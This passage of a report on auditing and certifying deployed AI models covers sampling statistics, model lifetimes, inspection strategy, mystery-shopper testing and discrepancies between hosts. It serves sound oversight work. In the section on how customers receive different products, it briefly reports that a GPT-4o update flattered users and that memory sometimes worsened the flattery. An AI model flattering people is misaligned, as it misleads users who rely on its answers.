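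A plan for software that detects strokes on brain scans might allow retraining on new scans, provided the software still finds at least 92% of the strokes in a fixed test set. The maker could then release an update that finds 93% without a new review, but not one that finds 91%. Using the software on children's scans would also need a new review if the plan covered only adults.

Plans like this would suit AI certificates, because the tester would know from them which changes to expect and what limits apply. They also give providers a reason to ask for wide limits. Schnurr notes that under the EU's rules providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the original assessment. If the plan for the stroke detector allowed any result above 80%, an update could miss many more strokes and still count as the approved product. The certifier should approve only changes whose effects it has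 good reason to accept, and should publish the limits so that customers know what the certificate covers.

### How long a version stays on sale

Retirement notices show how quickly a list of model names goes out of date. Lifetimes in the table run from the date in each snapshot's name to its retirement. This slightly overstates the time on sale, because the date in a name can be a few weeks before the launch.

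| Provider | Snapshots counted | Shortest | Median | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, retired from July 2025 to November 2026 | 11 | 12 months | 14 months | 25 months |
| OpenAI, language models due to close from December 2026 to April 2027 | 13 | 12 months | 18 months | 30 months |

These lifetimes are long enough for one yearly test but often too short for two. Between December 5, 2025 and December 5, 2026, Anthropic retired eight of the ten models it had been selling through its API. At the end of that year it sold 18 models, 16 of them new, so a certifier returning after a year would have found only two models from the previous visit still on sale.

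Turnover is faster in GitHub Copilot, which dropped 16 of the 21 models it offered in early April 2026 in under seven months. GitHub removed GPT-5.1 later that April and four more models in June (GitHub's *GPT-4.1 deprecated*, 2026, and two further notices). It then removed two Gemini models in July, six models on September 1 and three on October 19 (GitHub, 2026). Claude Haiku 4.5 is due to be removed on December 14.

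GitHub added other models to Copilot after the April count and removed them before the next one could take place. It had done this with at least 11 models by November 16, when it removed Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra from Copilot's business and enterprise plans, according to AI in Testing Daily's *Deterministic Controls for AI Testing Infrastructure* (2026). GitHub plans to remove six more by December 18. One of these is MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, whose launch in August led GitHub to retire its predecessor. KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Model Retirements* (2026) reports that replacement models switch on automatically unless an administrator has turned that option off. A customer could therefore move from a certified model to an uncertified one without choosing to.

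A retirement date may apply to only one seller or one group of customers. *Copilot streicht sechs Modelle zum 14. Dezember* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 will leave Copilot in December, although Anthropic will keep it available until at least June 2027. GitHub removed GPT-5.2 from most of Copilot but kept it for code reviews (*GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex deprecated*, 2026). It also let individual subscribers on annual plans keep Claude Sonnet 4.6 after other customers lost it (GitHub, 2026). This is another reason to list each seller separately and to record which customers can still buy the model.

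If a certifier compiles its list on one day a year and launches are spread evenly over the year, the chance that a version ever appears on the list is

P(listed) = min(1, L / 12)

where L is the number of months the version stays on sale. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 on July 24, so it spent less than four months in Copilot's business plans before leaving on November 16. A version with that lifetime has about a 32% chance of being on the list. One that lasts 14 months, the median for Anthropic's retired snapshots, will certainly appear once but has only a one in six chance of appearing twice. For most such versions, the tester would have no result from the previous year to compare with, so the record kept from certification is essential.

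A certifier can avoid most of these omissions by listing each version on the day it is certified and removing it on the day it is withdrawn. Sellers already announce most withdrawals. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, and GitHub gave 31 days' notice for its October removals. The list would include nearly every certified version, but it would not record short-lived faults within a version, which providers seldom announce in advance.

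## Random selection and the chance of catching a changed version

A certifier with a complete list still has to decide how many versions to test. Suppose the list holds 200 versions, ten of them have drifted, and the certifier draws 20 at random. That is the 10% rate that ENERGY STAR requires for most household appliances. Assume for now that a test always exposes a drifted version. The chance that the sample contains at least one is

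P(at least one) = 1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

where N is the number of versions on the list, D is the number that have drifted, n is the number tested, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible samples that contain no drifted version.

The chance of missing all ten drifted versions is easier to calculate one version at a time. The first has a 180 in 200 chance of being untested. If it is, the second has a 179 in 199 chance of also being untested, and so on down to 171 in 191 for the tenth. The ten fractions multiply to about 0.34, so the certifier has a 66% chance of finding at least one.

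The sample has a 66% chance of including at least one of the ten changed models, but it will usually miss most of them. It will contain none 34% of the time, exactly one 40% and more than one 26%. On average it contains one, and the other nine stay on sale with their certificates.

The odds for any one version are much worse. Its chance of being drawn in a given year is n/N, or 10%, however many others have changed. This is the figure to use as p₂ in the chain of six premises. Over five independent yearly draws the chance rises to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, but few AI models stay on sale for five years. A version that lasts 14 months usually goes through only one draw, so its chance of ever being tested is about 11.5%, and the test might come before the change.

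### What the sample is for

The right sample size depends on what the certifier wants to learn. It might want to estimate the compliance rate, to find at least one offender, or to find all of them. For the list of 200 with ten drifted versions, these aims need very different amounts of testing:

| Aim | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| A 95% chance of finding at least one drifted version | 51 |
| An estimate of the share that has drifted, to within about 3 percentage points | about 100 |
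| A 95% chance of finding all ten | 199 |

If 10 of 200 versions have changed since certification and the certifier tests all but one, there is a 5% chance that the skipped version is one of the 10. Any sample much smaller than the whole list will almost certainly miss at least one changed version.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks a random sample of the items a country has declared, to see whether any nuclear material is missing. According to *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, the agency bases the sample size on the probability of finding at least one defective item if the defects add up to a significant quantity of material. Finding one tampered item is enough to expose the whole diversion, since the same country is responsible for the rest. The agency uses an approximate formula, which calls for at most three more items than the exact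 one.

Drifted AI models are seldom connected in this way. Finding that one provider's system prompt has made its model worse gives almost no information about whether another provider has a bug. The 66% figure is therefore useful mainly when many changes have one cause, such as a host that has lowered the numerical precision of every model it serves. In that case, one failed test would give the certifier reason to check the host's other models.

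A fixed percentage is also a poor way to set the sample size. The North American Plant Protection Organization, NAPPO, which helps governments keep pests out of plant shipments, teaches inspectors that percentage sampling is inconsistent and "not technically defensible". The same problem arises with AI models. In each row below, 5% of the versions have drifted:

| Versions on the list | Drifted | Tests at a 10% rate | Chance of finding at least one | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
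|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 2 | 10% | 19 |
| 200 | 10 | 20 | 66% | 51 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 200 | over 99.9% | 58 |

ENERGY STAR's testing rates work tolerably well because its list of certified products is long. A certifier that used the same rates for a list of 20 AI models would run two tests a year and usually find no changed versions.

### How little 20 tests say about the rate

If 19 of the 20 sampled versions pass, the certifier could announce a compliance rate of 95%, close to ENERGY STAR's 94%, but it would know far less than ENERGY STAR does about untested products. The exact 95% confidence interval for its compliance rate runs from about 75% to 99.9%.

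The ends of the interval are the true compliance rates at which the result would become surprising. If only 75.1% of versions complied, a sample of 20 would contain 19 or more passes 2.5% of the time. If 99.9% complied, it would contain 19 or fewer passes about 2.5% of the time. Rates outside those limits fit the result worse. The calculation assumes a very long list, but the certifier has tested a tenth of this one, so the true interval is slightly narrower. The result is still compatible with nearly every product being sound and with more than a fifth being unsound.

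A clean sample is only weak evidence that no version has drifted. As NAPPO tells plant inspectors, sampling can show that an infestation is below some level but can never prove that there is none. If all 20 sampled versions pass, the list could still contain as many as 26 drifted ones. The chance of a clean sample falls below one in twenty only when the list contains 27 or more.

Such a small sample is even worse at showing a trend. A certifier that reports a 95% pass rate one year and 85% the next has found two more failures, which could easily be due to chance. Pooling several years' results would narrow the interval, but most of the models from the first year would no longer be on sale.

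### Testing every version

Appliance certifiers test a sample because they have too many products to test them all. ENERGY STAR's certifiers completed 1,218 tests in 2023. At testing rates of 5% to 10%, that implies very roughly 12,000 to 24,000 products, even with near-identical models counted as one. There are far fewer important AI models.

Kumar and Manning estimate in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) that about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps of training) as of April 2025. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses "systemic risk". A certifier could plausibly test 30 models a year, but Kumar and Manning expect the total to reach between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, with a median forecast of 165. The research group Epoch AI also warns that any rule based on a compute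 threshold must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

One way to raise the chance of catching a changed version is to count only models trained with at least a tenth of the computation used for the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning expect a steady 14 to 16 new models a year to meet that definition, which would be few enough to test them all. But the definition would leave out many models that are cheaper to train and have a great many users.

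The forecasts also count models, while a certifier needs a separate entry for each seller. Claude Opus 4.5 could have up to seven entries. At seven entries per model, the 30 models would produce 210 entries and the forecast 165 would produce 1,155. Retirements would shorten the list, because the forecast is a running total of models released. Modified versions, which Kumar and Manning leave out, would lengthen it. A comprehensive list is therefore likely to hold hundreds of entries, far fewer than ENERGY STAR's.

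The price of a test determines whether the certifier can afford to test every version. A full safety evaluation may need specialists to spend weeks trying to make a model misbehave, while a sameness check can be much quicker. Suppose a full evaluation costs $100,000, a sameness check costs $2,000, and the list again holds 200 versions, ten of which have drifted.

Fully evaluating a random 20 versions would cost $2 million and find one drifted version on average. Fully evaluating all 200 would find all ten but cost $20 million. The certifier could also run the short check on all 200 for $400,000 and fully evaluate only the versions it flags. If the short check catches seven of the ten drifted versions and wrongly flags ten unchanged ones, the certifier would need 17 full evaluations and would find seven drifted versions for $2.1 million in total, about the same cost as evaluating the random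 20.

At these error rates, checking every version finds more drifted versions per dollar as long as the short check costs less than about $61,500, which is more than 60% of the price of a full evaluation. This advantage depends on the short check being sensitive to the changes that matter. It would miss a change that shows up only under weeks of expert probing, so the certifier should still give a few randomly chosen versions the full evaluation, whether or not the short check flags them.

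For AI models, random selection is best used to decide which ones get the expensive tests. Randomly choosing which models get tested at all makes sense for refrigerators, because a certifier has to buy each one and ship it to a laboratory.

### Choosing by chance or by judgement

If the certifier can't test every version, it can pick some at random or choose the ones it most suspects. Random selection is unusual among established audit schemes. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), which examines other industries' audits for lessons about AI oversight, lists ten third-party schemes. Five, including those for children's products and nursing homes, cover everyone. Four choose their targets by risk, by complaints or by both. Only one, the Federal Communications Commission's checks on telecommunications equipment already on the market, selects at random.

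The best evidence on the choice comes from a field experiment on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which began in August 2009. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018). The *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018) describes the design. The researchers assigned 480 plants to a treatment group and 480 to a control group. In the year before the experiment, the average plant received about 1.2 inspections, and around 40% of plants received fewer than the rules prescribed. The regulator then doubled the inspection rate for the treatment group and had to assign the extra visits at random. The officials who decided whether to punish a plant did not know which group it was in.

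The extra inspections raised compliance only slightly and found fewer extreme violators than the inspections the regulator chose itself. Duflo and colleagues suspected that the extra visits were going to the wrong plants, so they built a model of the regulator's choices. They found that half of the plants received fewer than one of the regulator's chosen inspections a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. In simulations with the model, these chosen inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

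That ratio comes from the simulations. The experiment compared plants that got extra random visits with plants that did not, and did not test a fully random scheme against a fully targeted one. The result is still striking because the regulator had poor information about pollution, yet even a rough idea of which plants were polluting helped a lot.

Random inspections can still reduce harm. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) examines a programme in which the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, allocated some inspections by lottery. On average, each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a drop of 9%. The paper estimates that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending its inspectors to the workplaces where a visit was likely to help most. This estimate was possible only because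 the lottery had created comparable groups of inspected and uninspected workplaces.

An AI certifier would start with less information than either regulator. Gujarat's inspectors had dealt with the same plants for years, and plants that pollute heavily tend to keep doing so. A model that has been on sale for five months has no such history. The certifier would have to rely on other signs, such as a provider's past failures, an announced change to the serving stack or a rise in complaints.

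Complaints can be a good sign of a problem. *Outsider Oversight* cites research in which complaints about nursing homes predicted the homes' next inspection results, and it recommends a national system for reporting harm from algorithms. User complaints also preceded Anthropic's discovery of the faults in Claude Code in 2026. But some people complain more readily than others. *Outsider Oversight* notes that residents of low-income and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to report problems with their streets. Programmers who use a coding tool all day will probably notice a decline and say so publicly, but an applicant rejected by a hiring model has nothing to compare the decision with.

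One reason to select models at random is that providers cannot influence an honest lottery. If an official chooses the targets, a company can lobby that official, or learn which signs attract attention and avoid them. Random selection also implies no accusation, so a certifier can test a powerful provider without having to justify its suspicion.

A field experiment in Chile shows that inspections can be much less effective when they are predictable. The government bans the sale of hake, a popular fish, each September, when it breeds. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, had government inspectors visit some markets on a fixed schedule and others at unpredictable times, while researchers posing as shoppers tried to buy the fish. Unpredictable visits cut the share of vendors selling illegal hake by 19 percentage points, while predictable visits cut it by 6 points, a drop that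 could have been chance. Vendors moved their sales to days and markets that the inspectors didn't visit. Visiting twice a week instead of once brought no clear benefit, and may have helped vendors learn the inspectors' habits.

The experiment varied the timing of visits, not the method of choosing vendors, so it is stronger evidence against fixed dates than against targeting. A certifier that tests every model can still keep the date secret. It should also avoid ENERGY STAR's year of exemption after a test, which is as predictable as a fixed date.

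### Mixing the two

A mixed scheme can keep most of the benefit of each method. ENERGY STAR already uses one. In an example from AHAM's rules for appliance makers, a manufacturer with 40 basic models must have four tested. DOE and EPA nominate one each, and the laboratory draws two at random from the other 38, so each of those has about a 5% chance of being drawn. Manufacturers with more than ten models must have at least two tested, and those with ten or fewer must have one. An AI scheme could set a similar minimum so that every provider has at least one model tested each year.

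To see the effect on detection, suppose again that the list has 200 versions, ten of which have drifted, and that there is money for 20 tests. Suppose also that the certifier suspects 20 of the versions. Those 20 include five of the drifted versions if its suspicions are good, but only one if they are worthless, which is the average for a random group of 20.

| How the certifier uses 20 tests | Drifted versions found on average, good suspicions | Drifted versions found on average, worthless suspicions | Chance of testing any given unsuspected version |
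|---|---|---|---|
| All drawn from the whole list | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| Ten drawn from the suspects, ten from the rest | 2.8 | 1 | 5.6% |
| All on the suspects | 5 | 1 | 0% |

Worthless suspicions don't lower the average chance of catching a changed version, because picking versions for irrelevant reasons is no worse on average than picking them at random. The last column shows the danger of sending all the tests to suspected versions, which is that a provider that knows how to avoid suspicion can change its models without being tested. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* describes the same problem in tax auditing.

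 Their 2022 paper warns that without some randomness, one group of taxpayers might know that no audit is coming and stop complying.

The random part also lets the certifier estimate the compliance rate, because the certifier knows each version's chance of selection. Targeted sampling alone wouldn't allow this. *ISPM No. 31*, the international standard for sampling plant shipments, classes it as non-statistical because hand-picked items don't represent the rest. In the mixed scheme, the certifier tests half of the suspected versions, so each drifted version found among them counts as two in the estimate. It tests one in 18 of the others, so each drifted version found there counts as 18. The estimate is correct on average but varies widely with so few tests. If the certifier's suspicions are good, the ten tests on unsuspected versions will find nothing three times in four, and a single find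 adds 18 to the estimated number of drifted versions.

### Deterrence

Testing can also work by discouraging changes that providers would otherwise make. In the standard account, a firm complies if

p × F > g

where p is the chance of being caught, F is the penalty and g is the gain from breaking the rules.

Suppose a host could save $2 million a year by secretly serving a certified model at lower precision. The certifier tests 10% of versions each year, and its test catches this kind of change half the time, so the chance of catching the host is 5%. If the host would lose a certificate worth $10 million, its expected loss is only $500,000, and cheating is profitable. The penalty would have to exceed $40 million to make cheating unprofitable. Alternatively, the certifier could test every version each year. The chance of catching the host would then be 50% and its expected loss $5 million,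 which is more than the $2 million it would save.

A larger penalty could achieve the same result with fewer tests. If the host has ten certificates worth $10 million each and would lose them all, even a 5% chance of being caught costs it $5 million on average. By this reasoning, the certifier could test very rarely if the penalty were ruinous. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), a mathematical study of how audits affect people who game a system, finds that an auditor will move towards this approach if it bears none of the harm from false accusations. Since a test of a language model can produce false alarms, it is sensible to cap the penalty, but the certifier then has to test more often.

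The firm also acts on the chance of being caught that it believes it faces, which may differ from the real one. *Visible or Covert?* (2026), a study of ticket inspections on public transport, describes a trade-off between uniformed inspectors, who make passengers more aware of the risk, and plainclothes inspectors, who may catch more of the people who still don't pay. When the bus operator in Münster, Germany, put its inspectors in plain clothes in December 2016, they caught more passengers without a valid ticket. An AI certifier can get some of both benefits by publishing its testing rate and penalties while concealing which accounts it uses and when it tests.

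The evidence on whether audits deter violations is mixed. The Chilean inspections reduced open sales of hake by about 18 percentage points, but some vendors kept selling it from under the counter or claimed it was old frozen stock. With those sales included, the reduction was 13 points and could have been due to chance. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* notes that research findings conflict on the deterrent effect of tax audits, and that little is known about whether taxpayers have any idea how likely they are to be audited.

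Penalties can't deter accidental drift, because nobody decides to cause it. Anthropic sent requests to the wrong servers by accident in August 2025, for example, so there was no decision for a fine to change. The prospect of a penalty might persuade a provider to monitor its service more closely, which would shorten some accidents, but it might also discourage the provider from publishing what it finds. When the provider doesn't know about a fault, the certifier has to rely on detection alone, and a 10% random sample leaves nine out of ten of the affected versions untested that year.

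## Testing the model that customers actually receive

Once the certifier has drawn a version, the tester has to buy access to it, and the provider may give different accounts different products.

Off-the-shelf access to a hosted model means a paid account opened on the sign-up page that customers use, with normal settings and without notifying the provider. Nothing about the account should connect it to the certifier. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, already buys access this way. George Cameron, one of its founders, described a "mystery shopper policy" on the podcast Latent Space in early 2026. The company registers accounts outside its own web domain and runs tests that the AI labs cannot identify, although the labs know about the policy.

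A provider can also give testers early access to a model, a special account or a copy of the weights. OpenAI offered outside safety researchers early access to its reasoning model o3 when it announced the model in December 2024, as the programmer Simon Willison noted during the broadcast.

| How the tester gets the model | What a test can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Early access before release | Dangerous abilities, while there is still time to act | Anything the provider changes before launch |
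| Special account, perhaps with filters off | What the model can do when nothing blocks it | The filters and limits that customers meet |
| Copy of the weights from the maker | What those weights do on the tester's own machines | The provider's serving stack, and whether customers get the same weights |
| Ordinary paid account | What the whole service does for one kind of customer | The cause of a change, and abilities hidden behind filters |

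A certifier may need to test a model in several configurations, but it can't compare results across them. Suppose a model helps with 30 of 200 dangerous requests when its filters are off and with four when they are on, and the certifier records only the first result. A year later, a tester with an ordinary account, which has the filters on, finds that the model helps with 12. Customers can now get help with three times as many of these requests as at launch, but the drop from 30 to 12 looks like a large improvement. The certifier should therefore also run the test from an ordinary account on launch day and keep those results as the baseline for later tests.

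### When the tested model was not the one on sale

ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests AI models on visual puzzles, tested a preview of o3 at OpenAI's invitation. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that the preview solved 75.7% of a set of unpublished puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. On the same set, the released model scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). At medium, it gave no answer to seven of the 100 puzzles, which ARC Prize marked wrong, but it would have scored only 60% even if it had solved all seven.

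The high setting was hardly usable. The model answered 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right, but they tended to be the easier ones. Counting missing answers as wrong would lower the score to about 30%. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard. A certifier needs to decide how to score missing answers before testing starts, because customers also experience timeouts.

OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. It had less computing power for each answer, could read images, and had further training for chat and other product uses. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the public practice puzzles, but had not trained the released model on them directly. These are ordinary differences between a prototype and a product, but if a certifier had approved o3 based on the preview's results, the model would have changed between certification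 and release.

The mathematics scores are harder to interpret. In December OpenAI had announced that o3 solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard questions maintained by Epoch AI. Epoch AI tested the released model in April and got a score of about 10%. Crouse (2025) points out in *OpenAI's o3* that the set of problems had changed as well as the model. Elliot Glazer, FrontierMath's creator, said that OpenAI's announcement had also included a lower score of 10% or less, and he was fairly sure that the public had no way to reach the higher one. The released model may therefore have matched what OpenAI had shown under more ordinary conditions. According to Candid.Technology, Wenda Zhou of OpenAI explained that the company had optimised the released version for speed, cost and everyday use.

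A certifier would have to keep the test fixed to avoid this confusion, and keep a copy of every old version because tests contain mistakes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. A model's score might differ before and after the update even if the model had not changed.

Published scores still depend heavily on how the company ran the test. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its draft announcement listed a score of 98.6% on ARC Prize's newest puzzles, and the published version listed 99.99%. Fortune (2026) reported that ARC Prize's own assessment had found 99.9%, but only with a particular test set-up. OpenAI's spokesperson said changes between a draft and the final version were normal. An outsider with an ordinary account would need to know the exact set-up to check any of these figures.

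Meta's case involved LMArena, a public leaderboard where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better reply. In April 2025 Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its second place, with a score of 1417. But the model that earned the score was "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", an unreleased variant that Meta had tuned for conversation. The version that anyone could download ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to The Decoder (2025).

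Meta replied that it experimented with many kinds of variant and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges that LMArena's rules did not forbid customised models and that the variant's name included the word "experimental". LMArena answered that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. It published more than 2,000 of the paired replies, added the downloadable version and changed its policy, according to the statement quoted by Willison (2025). In the published replies, the experimental variant wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons.

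LMArena could make the comparison quickly because Meta had released the standard model's weights. If the model had been closed, LMArena would have had to wait for the provider to sell the standard version and then buy access to it.

Researchers whose complaints Willison summarised said that some providers had also been testing several variants privately on the leaderboard. Arena, formerly LMArena, replied that any provider may submit as many public and private variants as capacity allows. This practice matters to a certifier even when the variants are equally good. Arena quoted a margin of error of ±27 points for one model's score. With that margin, the highest score among ten equally good variants would be about 21 points too high on average. If the provider certified that variant, a later test would probably give a lower score even though nobody had changed the model.

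### One model, many hosts

Anyone can download an open-weight model and sell access to it, but these hosts don't always reproduce the original. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, received many complaints about Kimi K2's tool calls, the structured instructions a model writes for other programs, such as search engines. Moonshot's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each host 4,000 requests and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's own service.

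The main measure shows whether the host's copy calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's:

F1 = 2 × (requests on which both call a tool) / (host's tool calls + Moonshot's tool calls)

A score of 100% would mean that they always agreed. Moonshot's own service averaged only 84% in repeated tests because the model's replies vary, so Moonshot accepts anything above 80%. In November 2025 the company tested 12 outside hosts on the September version of K2, and ten passed. The other two, Groq and Nebius, scored 70% and 51%. Nebius's copy called a tool 644 times, compared with 1,274 for Moonshot's. By the formula, the two agreed on about 485 calls, so Nebius's copy left out nearly 800 calls that Moonshot's model made and added about 160 of its own.

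Moonshot also checks whether each tool call follows the required format. Five hosts, including Groq, got every call right, while four got only 72% or 73% right. Those four may simply have installed standard software, since two widely used free serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, scored 76% and 73% in the same test. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces much of the trouble with K2 to its chat template, the rules for turning a conversation into the text the model reads.

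In these comparisons, Moonshot uses its own service as the reference, though it competes with the hosts for customers and promotes its service with the results in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025). It has also published half of the test requests, so a host could tune its system to them. An independent certifier should keep its test requests private and choose its own reference.

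In August 2025 Artificial Analysis compared companies hosting gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI had just released. It ran a 30-question mathematics competition 32 times on each host. Willison (2025) lists the results in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*. Six hosts each had a typical score of 93.3%, or 28 questions right. Amazon scored 83.3%, Microsoft's Azure 80%, and CompactifAI, which sells compressed models, 36.7%.

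Azure was running an old version of vLLM that ignored the customer's choice of reasoning effort and always used medium, even though Artificial Analysis had asked for high. A tester who left the setting at medium would have missed the fault, so testers should also try the other settings that customers pay for. Microsoft fixed the fault, and by August 20 Azure and Groq had both risen to 93.3%.

Artificial Analysis began a broader comparison in August 2026. For each open-weight model, it runs the official weights on its own machines and gives every host the same tests of tool calling, scientific reasoning and recall from long documents. It then expresses each host's score as a percentage of its own machines' score. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) found that 24 of 103 endpoints scored below the reference by more than chance would explain:

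| Model | Endpoints tested | Below the reference | Range, as % of the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22 | 0 | 97.5 to 101.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26 | 10 | 67.2 to 99.3 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 22 | 5 | 78.6 to 104.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 16 | 5 | 78.2 to 104.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 12 | 2 | 91.0 to 101.5 |
| Muse Spark Open | 5 | 2 | 93.4 to 99.9 |

An earlier statistical comparison found that 11 of 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models deviated from the published weights. The table adds the causes and sizes of such gaps. Lower numerical precision had little effect. All three endpoints that ran GLM-5.3 Flash with four-bit weights matched the eight-bit reference. Limits on reply length lowered scores more, because they cut the model off before it had finished reasoning. One host of GLM-5.3 allowed about 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per reply and scored 7.6% on the science questions,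 compared with 63.6% for the reference.

The overall index understates how bad that is for some customers. A host that scored 7.6% on the science questions but matched the reference on the other two tests would still have an index of 71%. Someone using it for short questions might not notice a problem, while a scientist would get almost no correct answers.

A host's past results are also an uncertain guide to its current performance. In the retest of August 20, 2025, Amazon had the lowest score for gpt-oss-120b, at 80%. Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* now gives Amazon 104% of the reference, the highest of 15 hosts. Groq, which had matched the best hosts after its repair, is at 90%, and Google is lowest at 78%. The tests differ, so these figures don't measure how much each service changed. But a certifier that tested one host in 2025 would have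 learned little about the others, or about the same host a year later.

The index has two limits as a template for certification. An outsider can't run a closed model's weights, so the tester would have to compare the model's replies with ones saved at certification. Artificial Analysis also uses each model's highest reasoning setting and the longest replies a host allows, according to *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*. This compares hosts fairly but doesn't show what a customer gets with the default settings.

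In 2026 Moonshot AI replaced its verifier with a broader one that also checks image reading, long answers and programming. Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* estimates that a full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each. Moonshot plans a public leaderboard and gives hosts early access to new models so they can find faults before customers do. Hosts can also run the verifier themselves, and NVIDIA has published its results for its copy of Kimi K2.5. Self-testing helps hosts find faults, but it doesn't provide independent evidence about the model customers receive.

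### Which customer?

A provider's customers may not all receive the same product, and the clearest example is the difference between the app and the endpoint. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent 100 sensitive questions and statements to ChatGPT and Google's Gemini through both the web app and the endpoint. GPT-4o, used as a judge, classified 18% of each app's replies as moderated (refused or toned down), compared with 13% from ChatGPT's endpoint and 9% from Gemini's.

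The size of the gap is uncertain. A difference of five replies in 100, as for ChatGPT, could easily be due to chance, and the judges often disagreed. A separate classifier labeled 82% of app replies and 58% of endpoint replies as moderated, a gap in the same direction. A tester who used only the endpoint could therefore misjudge how the app treats such requests.

The model a customer receives can also depend on region and subscription. A provider may adapt its filters to local law, or give cheaper plans shorter replies and a smaller model at busy times. GitHub has removed models from its business plans while leaving them on others. A tester in Washington with the most expensive plan may never test the product that most people use.

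Providers also try out changes on some of their users. Before OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update that flattered people, it gave the update to a small group of users. During such a trial, two customers with the same plan in the same city can get different models under the same name.

Customers may also get different answers because some apps save facts from earlier conversations and add them to later requests. A user who has told the app about a heart condition may get different exercise advice than a user who hasn't, even without any drift. A new test account has no such history, so its results are easy to compare over time but may not match what a long-standing customer sees. This difference can affect safety, since OpenAI found that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's flattery worse.

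### Sampling accounts and channels

The tester should therefore sample the ways of reaching a model as well as the models. Suppose a provider sells an app in four regions with three subscription plans, and an endpoint in the same four regions. That makes 16 combinations. The tester could always test the two with the most users and draw three of the other 14 at random. Each of the 14 would have about a 21% chance of being tested, so the provider couldn't safely neglect any of them. The certifier needs a reference record for every combination it might draw, because the app's later replies should be compared with the app's replies at certification.

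The choice of channel affects p₃, the chance that the tester gets what customers get. Suppose 40% of changes affect only the app, 20% affect only the endpoint and 40% affect both. A tester who uses only the endpoint can encounter 60% of the changes, so p₃ is at most 0.6. Using only the app raises the limit to 0.8. Using both removes this limit, though the tester could still have the wrong region or plan.

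Several accounts are needed to find experiments. If a provider gives a changed model to a fraction q of its accounts, the chance that at least one of k test accounts receives it is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If a provider runs an experiment on 5% of accounts, a single test account has a 5% chance of being included. With 20 test accounts, the chance that at least one is included is 64%, and it takes 59 to reach 95%. Sending more questions from one account doesn't raise the chance if the provider assigns the experiment by account.

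Spreading the questions over many accounts makes small differences between accounts harder to detect. If a tester splits 400 questions evenly among 20 accounts, each account gets only 20. That is enough to notice that the model refuses half of the requests from one account and one in twenty from the others, but not to notice a rise from one in twenty to two in twenty. The tester can begin with a few questions per account and send more to any account whose results look unusual.

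Twenty accounts at $20 a month each would cost $400 a month, but labour could cost much more because apps are often hard to automate. Lipphardt and colleagues tried to control the web apps with a program, failed, and entered every question by hand. At two minutes per question, a test with 4,000 requests, like Moonshot's, would take one person about 133 hours. The long test should therefore be run on the endpoint and a shorter one on the app.

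### Buying in secret

Providers can object that secret testing breaks their terms of service, which may forbid automated use of an app or several accounts for one customer. For a voluntary certificate, the simplest answer is to have the provider agree in the contract to secret testing through anonymous purchases. Artificial Analysis has a similar understanding with the labs it tests.

However, a contract with the model's maker doesn't bind an independent host. If Moonshot certified Kimi K3, the other companies that serve it would not have agreed to testing. Certifying each seller separately avoids most of this problem, since an uncertified host would have no label to check. A tester would need legal protection to test a seller's model without its consent. A reasonable rule would stop a provider from suing an accredited tester or closing its accounts solely because of the test, as long as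 the tester limited its traffic and left other customers' data alone.

The provider may still block an account without knowing it belongs to a tester. AI companies have good reasons to look for groups of disguised accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, according to *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*. Those accounts made more than 16 million exchanges, or about 670 each. A tester who sent 200 questions from each of 20 accounts would make only 4,000 requests, but the pattern might look similar. An independent office could hold a sealed list of the test accounts and confirm to the provider, after the test, that a blocked account was legitimate. The tester should then record the test as incomplete, since a block isn't evidence of drift.

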